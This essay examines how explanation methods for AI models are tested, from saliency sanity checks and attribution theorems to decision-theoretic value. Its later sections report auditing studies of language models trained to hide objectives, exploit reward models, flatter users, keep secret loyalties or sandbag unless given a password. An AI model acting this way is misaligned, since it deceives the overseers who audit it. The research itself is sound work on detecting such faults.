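*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more basic check. The researchers replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a new model to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of the properly trained model. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the model learned. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed. Guided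 backpropagation, a variant that discards negative influences as it works back through the network, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

> After random replacement of all the model's weights, the rank correlation between the old and new maps shall be below 0.2.

The result can depend on how testers compare the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the positive and negative signs in its maps, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. When they ignored the signs, the maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird stayed visible. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the images, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original procedure,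 for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It can rule out bad methods, but a pass proves little, because a method that drew fresh random noise each time would also pass.

### Forecasting the output

In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict a model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to test whether more faithful explanations help. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. The highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

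Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, so a fidelity pass mark of 70% would have been of little use to these readers. A requirement could test the readers directly:

> After 20 practice cases, at least 80% of readers shall correctly forecast the model's output on at least 16 of 20 new cases.

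Someone who guesses between two outputs gets 16 or more out of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. But this would be a hard test to pass, because even with perfect heatmaps, some people did well and others stayed near chance. If those near chance averaged 50%, at most about 63% of participants can have reached 16.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the AI used. With fully correct heatmaps, 14 of 51 described it correctly and 31 named something else, including some who had forecast well. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor substitute for testing them.

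A physician could predict perfectly that the pneumonia model will give asthma patients low scores without realising that this is dangerous. Twenty ordinary cases may also include nobody with asthma. Whether people notice faults needs a separate test.

### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

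They define six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

|top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

Stricter measures of agreement between two explanations also require their shared top features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs, one through rank correlation and the other pair by pair. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

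> In 95% of cases, the two named attribution methods shall share at least four of their top five inputs.

This is easier to achieve when there are fewer inputs. One of the study's datasets has seven, and two random lists of five would share at least four of them 52% of the time. For another dataset, which has 20 inputs, the figure is about 0.5%. Agreement also doesn't show that either method is right, and developers can train for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust the amount of disagreement when training the model.

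Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settle disagreements between explanation methods, and 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or "don't know". A contract should therefore name the method and its settings in advance, so that the supplier can't choose whichever explanation looks best.

### What the theorems rule out

The disagreement might not matter if one of the popular methods were reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of them can do no better than guessing at some common tasks. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are both "complete" and "linear". A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over some baseline cases. If a model adds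 up separate functions, one for each input, a linear method scores each input as if its function were the whole model.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one input. Suppose a model gives a patient with a heart rate of 90 a risk of 0.6, and the average risk over the baseline patients is 0.4. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.2. Nobody can tell from this number whether the risk is rising or falling at 90, because in either case changes to the model far from 90 can always bring the baseline average back to 0.4.

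For any test that relies only on such attributions, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that has a given behaviour, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

This worst-case result applies to sufficiently flexible model classes, such as neural networks, but not to linear models. Explanation methods might do better on trained models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks using eight standard datasets. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular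 data, but no method did on images.

SHAP describes how a case differs from the average. These experiments test it on other questions, but people do use it for those questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a second theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When inputs are strongly related, no ranking can include every input while being both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry similar information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next may produce one that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it can't be stable. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings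 that were unstable in this way.

> Across 25 retrained models, no pair of inputs shall swap places more than once, unless the explanation reports them as tied.

Caraker and colleagues show that averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduces the rate of swaps to below 1%, but requires reporting ties. The average describes the whole group of models, but a hospital uses only one. An unstable ranking may be more accurate for someone checking that model.

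### What would a correct explanation be?

Most of these problems would be smaller if testers had a correct explanation to compare with. They usually lack one for real models and data, which is why Baer and colleagues simulated theirs. Experts can't reliably supply one, because a model may use a real pattern that they don't know about. Haufe and colleagues argue that correctness has to be defined for each use, based on what the reader needs to know. For several uses, they propose a minimum condition that a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all fail this condition by marking suppressors as important, which are inputs that improve predictions without being associated with the target. Testers can check the condition on artificial data with known associations, although such data reproduces only part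 of what happens in real data.

Other recent definitions concern the model alone. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. A requirement could be:

> For every patient rated low-risk, the system shall give a set of at most five inputs that provably guarantees the rating.

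A supplier can prove this kind of correctness, whereas deletion tests can't provide a proof. But *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) notes that these explanations tend to be long, because the proof covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. A prediction may also have many such explanations, and someone has to choose among them.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) instead requires the model to calculate its output from the attributions, so that the two always match. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes corrected SHAP scores but leaves their exact computation to future work. Leue and colleagues want more than provable correctness; an explanation must also measurably help its intended readers understand.

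The asthma fault shows why the second half matters. If a model contained the rule "asthma means low risk", "asthma" would be a correct abductive explanation for a patient with asthma. It would also meet Haufe and colleagues' condition, because asthma was associated with fewer deaths in the hospital records. Even though the explanation met both standards, the hospital would still need someone to read it and object.

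### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from their theorem: define the task exactly, then query the model directly. Suppose the question is whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Testers can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and see whether the output moves. If the model's output can't change too steeply, a sensitive region can't be very narrow, so random samples will eventually hit it. With *n* samples of one input, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

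1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))^*n*,

where *δ* is how far testers vary the input, *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With *δ* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five samples give a sensitivity of 92%. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for ten pixels it is roughly 20,000. That is still cheap for most models, although for a large neural network the supplier would first have to justify the value of *L*.

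The asthma question is easier still, because asthma is either present or absent:

> For at least 99% of test patients, changing "no asthma" to "asthma" shall not lower the predicted risk.

This test needs one extra run of the model per patient. The result doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method, the impossibility theorems don't apply, and the model's own output is the ground truth. A supplier can't easily game the test, provided that the altered records look like real ones. But the test works only because someone has already thought of asthma, and it no longer involves an explanation. To find faults that nobody has named, a hospital with a reference model it trusted could search for the maximum deviation from that model. Without one, it would have to rely on people noticing something odd in an explanation.

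## Do explanation methods find faults known to be in a model?

A hospital that has to rely on people noticing something odd in an explanation can at least measure how often they do. It can give them models with planted faults and not tell them which models are faulty. A full test also needs sound models, to measure false alarms, and a comparison group that doesn't see the explanations, because people can often tell from the outputs alone that a model is faulty. If 65% of reviewers find a fault without the explanations and 70% find it with them, the explanations raised the detection rate by only 5 percentage points.

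Experiments that test whether readers can find a known fault are the closest existing ones to an acceptance test. They have a reader, a task with a known right answer, and a score that can fall below a pass mark. A fidelity score involves no reader, and forward simulation tests whether readers can predict an output, which they may do without noticing that it is dangerous. However, many published known-fault studies leave out either the sound models or the comparison group.

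### Image classifiers, 2020 to 2023

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, a faulty model that relied on the background of the photographs got a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With the third kind, both models got 3. Most testers said the maps for the faulty model didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The testers firmly rejected another model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong, so a group without maps might have rejected it just as often.

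The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), included such a group. It also varied what people knew, by warning some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on something irrelevant. Apart from the comparison group, participants saw one of three explanations: a saliency map, the most influential training examples, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes. The table gives the median willingness to recommend the model, where 5 means "definitely":

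| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The training examples lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount. Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV needs someone to name the suspicious concept, so it helps in much the same situations as changing "no asthma" to "asthma" and rerunning the model.

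The researchers also found false alarms when they compared saliency maps without human reviewers. On hand X-rays, the maps tended to highlight a hospital's tag even when the model did not rely on it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal irrelevant signals that the user doesn't know about.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face sticker on any picture usually produced the answer "bullfrog", and a fork sometimes produced "cicada". They then tried nine tools that generate or select images likely to provoke a given wrong answer, so that people might recognise the trigger in those images. A thousand people tried to pick the trigger from eight options; 100 saw images from each tool, and another 100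 saw images from all nine.

No single tool got people above 50% correct on average at identifying triggers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed, 50% correct would mean that only about 43% had recognised it. People did slightly better with all the tools together than with the best one alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues tried 16 attribution methods on pictures containing a trigger, and most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking it.

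A real reviewer would have a harder task, with no list of eight options and no certainty that the model had a fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) raises the related problem that studies create unrealistic expectations when they show people only the cases containing a bug. Reviewers of the pneumonia model, for example, would probably spot the asthma fault sooner if every explanation they saw was for a patient with asthma.

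### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers later applied the design to language models in "auditing games". In the best-known game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models (the programs that score answers during training) rate highly, including exploiting their errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

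The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. Since the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, the game can't show whether access to the weights or access to the data made the difference. The study also introduced a technique that needs no internal access. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information that the model learned to hide when answering. The game used only one model, which was faulty, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

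Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model using their tool for describing activations in words. The agents beat the baselines and sometimes found the model's objective without the training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary by Dubach (2026), reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines, but this means they still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The descriptions sometimes include false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them mainly for repeated themes.

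### Hit rates by tool

AuditBench is a much larger successor, with 56 versions of one language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some versions with example conversations and into others with documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

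The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with the helper | 53.2% |
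| Fixing the first words of the model's reply, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The top three tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker method against confession, which were among the easiest. On models with the stronger method, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

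Explanation methods did help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that use only prompts.

A tool can also reveal relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A contract that measured only whether the right features appeared would have counted this as a success.

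Two other studies report similar results for sparse autoencoders. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow secret rules, for instance about when to buy a car. When asked about their rule, some models explained it truthfully, some gave a false explanation and some gave none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the other models, gradient-based attribution methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) got so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left the method out of their main results.

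Investigators can't always rely on prompting either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a planted loyalty to a particular party. When auditors didn't know whom the loyalty served, none of five prompting techniques detected it, even if the auditors knew what would activate it. The techniques raised no false alarms on three untrained models, but this means little because they never flagged the loyal ones.

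### A game with sound models

All the AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, so the agent was not penalised for a wrong guess. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did penalise false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, and a model that does this might seem too weak to be dangerous. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners built five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

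Unusually, the game had a pass mark. The investigators had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every model that was not sandbagging. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. This is close to what a contract would need, since it limits misses and false alarms and requires reasons that someone else can follow.

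After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three sound models of sandbagging. They had relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, and the decoys' odd habits misled them. Probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations, here for signs of deception) flagged one sandbagging model but also gave false alarms.

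In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team still got only two of five right. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that these would have changed the result.

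The game included too few models to establish a detection rate. Catching one of two sandbagging models is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

### What a detection rate covers

A larger experiment can establish a rate, but only for the kinds of fault planted, by those investigators, on that model. In AuditBench, all three made a difference or plausibly could have:

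- **Fault.** With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17.
- **Investigator.** Giving the agent a helper to write prompts raised its success rate by more than 15 points. A stronger agent might need less help, and a person might do better or worse.
- **Model.** The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours.

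The number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. Each tool had 896 runs, but they covered only 14 behaviours. The evidence for how well a tool would find a fifteenth behaviour is therefore closer to 14 observations than to 896.

Even so, these rates are well below the 95% the hospital needed. In the earlier example, 20 of every 1,000 candidate models were faulty and the hospital could tolerate one undetected fault. Reviewers who caught 58% of the faulty models would miss about eight. A detection rate of 86.6%, the best AuditBench result on the easiest models, would still leave nearly three undetected. Clinicians reading a small pneumonia model face a different task and may do much better, but only a test on that task would justify assuming a 95% detection rate.

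### Are natural faults harder to find?

There are good reasons to think explanation methods can find faults planted in a model. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to make the model associate it unusually strongly with the wrong answer. Language models with planted faults have usually had brief extra training on one behaviour, which can leave obvious traces in their activations.

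Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether internal tools can find a quirk. They used seven methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied greatly. One method, meant to be more realistic, altered part of the data in the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end, and it often produced quirks that were harder to find. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still.

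The most direct evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for strange behaviour in language models' responses to a large set of mostly real user prompts, without planting any faults first. They then edited the prompts to find out what caused the behaviour. In one case, a model gave 2 to 9 as the range of numbers returned by a function called with the values 10 and 2, when the right answer was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

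An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a tool that answers questions about activations, the one that describes activations in words, or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models studied, whichever of three AI systems made them.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word, while the cause of a natural fault is usually already in the prompt. The tools typically showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one led to the other. The same would probably happen with the pneumonia model. A readout that lists "asthma" for a patient with asthma looks normal, and it doesn't show the fault, which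 is that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

The agents in this experiment could not edit the prompt and rerun the model, which a real reviewer could do. Their task, predicting the effect of one edit, also differs from searching for a fault. The experiment is evidence against the tools mainly in cases where a reviewer cannot edit the prompt and rerun the model either.

Planted faults aren't always easier to find than accidental ones, though. The team that built the sandbagging models was trying to fool the investigators, and accidental faults may be less well hidden. Failure to find planted faults is therefore worrying when they are simple and undisguised, as in *Pando*, but we learn less from a method's success on them.

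### Making planted faults more realistic

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which training method produces faults most like natural ones. A supplier could report the worst result as well as the average. Doing so in AuditBench would have prevented anyone from quoting the 86.6%.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking each faulty model before using it in a test. The model should show the fault, be about as capable as the original, and have similar ordinary answers and activations. Many published models fail this check. Some of the *Pando* models had become worse at ordinary conversation. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, one internal tool tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore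 explain part of the tools' poor results.

They also propose a simple repair, averaging the faulty model's weights with the original's. In one case, a mixture of 80% faulty model and 20% original showed the fault about as often as before and regained some of the lost medical accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then built 163 medical models with planted biases, such as giving Asian patients lower doses or diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. An AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Realism had no consistent effect. The tools revealed more about racially biased models when their medical accuracy was better, but less about gender-biased models when their conversation was better. So testers can use the check to rule out damaged models, but not to predict how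 far a detection rate will fall on natural faults. They also warn that developers could optimise for these measures without making the models more realistic.

The hospital has an easier option, because retraining a small model from scratch takes few resources. The supplier could alter the patient records, for example by removing most deaths among people with diabetes, and train a new model on them. The model would learn the fault from misleading records, much as the 1990s models learned about asthma, and there would be no extra training stage to leave traces. The supplier would still have to confirm that each model had learned the fault, and someone other than the reviewers would have to choose which records to alter.

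## How can an explanation's value for a decision be calculated?

A detection rate measures how many faults readers notice, but not whether their decisions improved as a result or how much better those decisions could have been. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to calculate both. The paper treats an explanation as information and defines its value as how much it improves decisions on a specified task. An earlier philosophical paper, *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022), applies the principle that different ends call for different means to explanations, but doesn't include a way to calculate their value.

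### The best possible decision

The method comes from statistical decision theory, which describes a decision in four parts. The actions are what the decision-maker can do. The states are the possible facts that matter but nobody knows yet. A utility function scores each action in each state, and a prior gives the probability of each state before the decision-maker has any information about the particular case.

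In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed amount, here 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease (this and the other patient numbers below are invented), biopsying everyone would score 0.40 on average and biopsying nobody would score 0.50. Without information about individual patients, the best choice is therefore to biopsy nobody.

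Suppose half the patients have records that indicate a 70% risk and the other half have records that indicate a 10% risk. A physician who knew this would biopsy the first group, for an average of 0.70, and leave the second alone, for an average of 0.50. The overall average is 0.60. Nobody working from the same records can do better, so an explanation can add at most 0.10 over the blind choice.

In general, the best score that anyone can reach with information *V* is

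R(*V*) = average over *v* of [max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)],

where *v* is what the decision-maker sees in one case, *a* is an action, *s* is the state and *u* is the utility. This is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how likely each state is given each *v*, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Without any information about the case, the formula reduces to R(∅) = max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*)).

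Information that never changes the best action is worth nothing on this measure. Suppose a saliency map marks a certain patch of lung in 70% of the high-risk patients and 40% of the low-risk ones. For someone who sees only the map, a marked patch raises the estimated risk of disease from 40% to 48%. A biopsy becomes worthwhile only at 50%, so the map's value on its own is zero.

### Three quantities

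Guo and colleagues define three values. For the worked example, suppose physicians biopsy 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group without an explanation, and 90% and 10% with one.

| Quantity | Formula | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(records) − R(∅) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Value beyond what people already know | R(records) − R(people's decisions) | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
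| Measured effect on people | average score with the explanation − average score without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

The theoretical value measures how much telling cases apart could improve the decision, so it doesn't depend on the explanation. To compare explanation methods, Guo and colleagues split this value into two parts. R(explanation) − R(∅) is the part the explanation conveys by itself, and R(records) − R(explanation) is the part the reader still has to get from the records.

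Calculating the second quantity requires the decisions people make without the explanation. An ideal decision-maker sees only those decisions, not the records, and makes the best use of them. This separates what people know from how well they act on it. In the example, the ideal decision-maker would do what the physicians did, so it would perform as well as they did.

An explanation can add more than its theoretical value if the physicians are too keen on biopsies. Suppose they biopsy all of the high-risk group and 60% of the low-risk group. They then score 0.48, which is worse than the blind choice of biopsying nobody, which scores 0.50. An explanation that made their decisions perfect would add 0.12, more than the theoretical value. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the prior might have helped. Here, the physicians could have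 used the prior to work out that biopsying nobody scores 0.50.

They also ran a demonstration on real hospital records, using chest X-rays and a no-biopsy score of 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of that score. They compared LIME, SHAP and two explanations that showed a similar patient. The similar-patient explanations conveyed more on their own than LIME or SHAP did, but all four fell well short of 0.12. The value beyond what people already knew was also about 0.12, which would mean that the radiologists had contributed almost nothing, and that seems unlikely. The "human" decisions came from a simple rule applied to findings in the radiologists' reports, and the disease was heart trouble that the researchers diagnosed from blood tests.

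A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the second quantity can guide the design of explanations. In the experiment, 421 people estimated house prices alone and then again with an AI's prediction. One version of the AI used two inputs that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so it had information to add to people's own judgement. With this AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw no explanation, by 5.88 when they saw SHAP scores, and by 6.94 when the SHAP display also highlighted the inputs through which the AI added information that people lacked. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because they had built the missing information into the task.

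### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Most explanations are calculated from the model's inputs and its prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worthless to the ideal decision-maker who already has both:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction).

The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that if one piece of information can be produced from another without knowing the state, it can't be more useful than the original. An explanation is calculated from the model's inputs and prediction, so adding it to them can't raise the score. It can't lower the score either, since the decision-maker can ignore it. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for someone who has all the model's inputs.

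The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how every possible record relates to the disease. Physicians don't know this, so an explanation can still help them even if it adds no information to the record.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which explanations can help real people. Some people get only an imprecise understanding of what the records contain, and they may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the disease than how the raw records do. Others judge the risks correctly but choose carelessly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation may help them recognize when the prediction is right and rely on it in those cases. Someone who knows nothing about how the records, the predictions and the disease are related can't benefit in either way. That person would need an explanation that directly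 states how likely the prediction is to be correct.

Anyone who requires an explanation for a decision therefore assumes a particular human limitation. They could state that limitation in the requirement, for example that emergency physicians have no time to read the whole record.

### Three experiments recalculated

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two published human trials and to an audit of their own. In the first trial, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the second, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. In the audit, the reader judged whether a language model was toxic. In all three, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0, so the effects are changes in accuracy.

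| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Randomly highlighted words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment, books | Four types | 0 to +1 |
| Sentiment, beer | Four types | −2 to 0 |
| Toxicity audit | One or two features | 0 |
| | Three features | +2 (1 to 3) |
| | Five features | +4 (3 to 5) |

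Without help, people trying to spot fake reviews captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so explanations had plenty of room to improve their decisions. But random highlighting, which contains no information about the model, achieved most of the gain, perhaps by making people read more carefully. A positive effect on decisions therefore doesn't show that an explanation's content caused it, so an acceptance test should include a sham explanation for comparison.

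In the sentiment trial, the explanations conveyed almost no information that people's decisions didn't already contain, with one exception among the book reviews. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result, but this goes a bit further than their theory allows, because an explanation that conveys little by itself might still help people use the text better. Guo and colleagues think most of the potential benefit in the fake-review task arises this way.

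The audit used two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on comments that weren't toxic. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of human readers. It saw a prompt, the text that one of the two small models had produced from that prompt, and descriptions of the most important sparse-autoencoder features. Qwen3-14B had also written those descriptions.

An ideal reader would have needed only three features to get within 4% of the full theoretical value. The stand-in gained just 2 points from three features and was still improving at five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the features contained useful information but the stand-in failed to extract much of it. Similarly, the AuditBench agent saw features about programming competitions but kept asking generic questions.

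The ideal reader had an easier job than a real auditor, though. It could learn from labelled examples of the same two models, so any incidental difference between them would count as useful information. A third model might not share those signs. The instructions also differed. Qwen3-14B was told that it was a security analyst only in the version with features. This probably didn't matter much, since the same wording with one feature had no effect.

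### Setting a pass mark, or dropping the requirement

In the biopsy example, physicians could gain 0.06 over what they already do. A hospital might decide that an explanation has to deliver half of that to be worth the reading time:

> Physicians who see the explanation shall score at least 0.03 more per decision, on average, than physicians who do not, with 95% confidence.

Even if the explanation made physicians perfect, a fair test would need about 1,640 decisions with it and as many without it to give the supplier an 80% chance of passing, assuming that the decisions are independent. Much of the noise comes from luck, since three in ten high-risk patients turn out to be healthy. If the hospital scored each biopsy by the patient's estimated risk instead of the result, about 280 decisions in each group would be enough, but the hospital would have to trust the risk estimates.

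Two checks could save the cost of the trial. The first uses only past records with known outcomes. Suppose those records showed risks of 48% and 32% in the two groups. Neither reaches 50%, so the best choice is to biopsy nobody. No explanation of those records could improve on that choice, so the theoretical value is zero, and the hospital should drop the requirement or collect better data.

For the second check, the hospital records what physicians decide without an explanation. If they already biopsy 95% of the high-risk group and only 5% of the low-risk group, they score 0.585. The ideal score is 0.6, so an explanation could add at most 0.015. This is half the pass mark, and no supplier could meet the requirement. The safest figure for this check is the ideal score minus the physicians' actual score. The value beyond what people already know can understate how much an explanation could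 add, as it did for the physicians who ordered too many biopsies.

These checks can rule out a requirement only for the decision they cover. A release reviewer looking for the asthma fault has different actions and states to consider, so would need a separate calculation.

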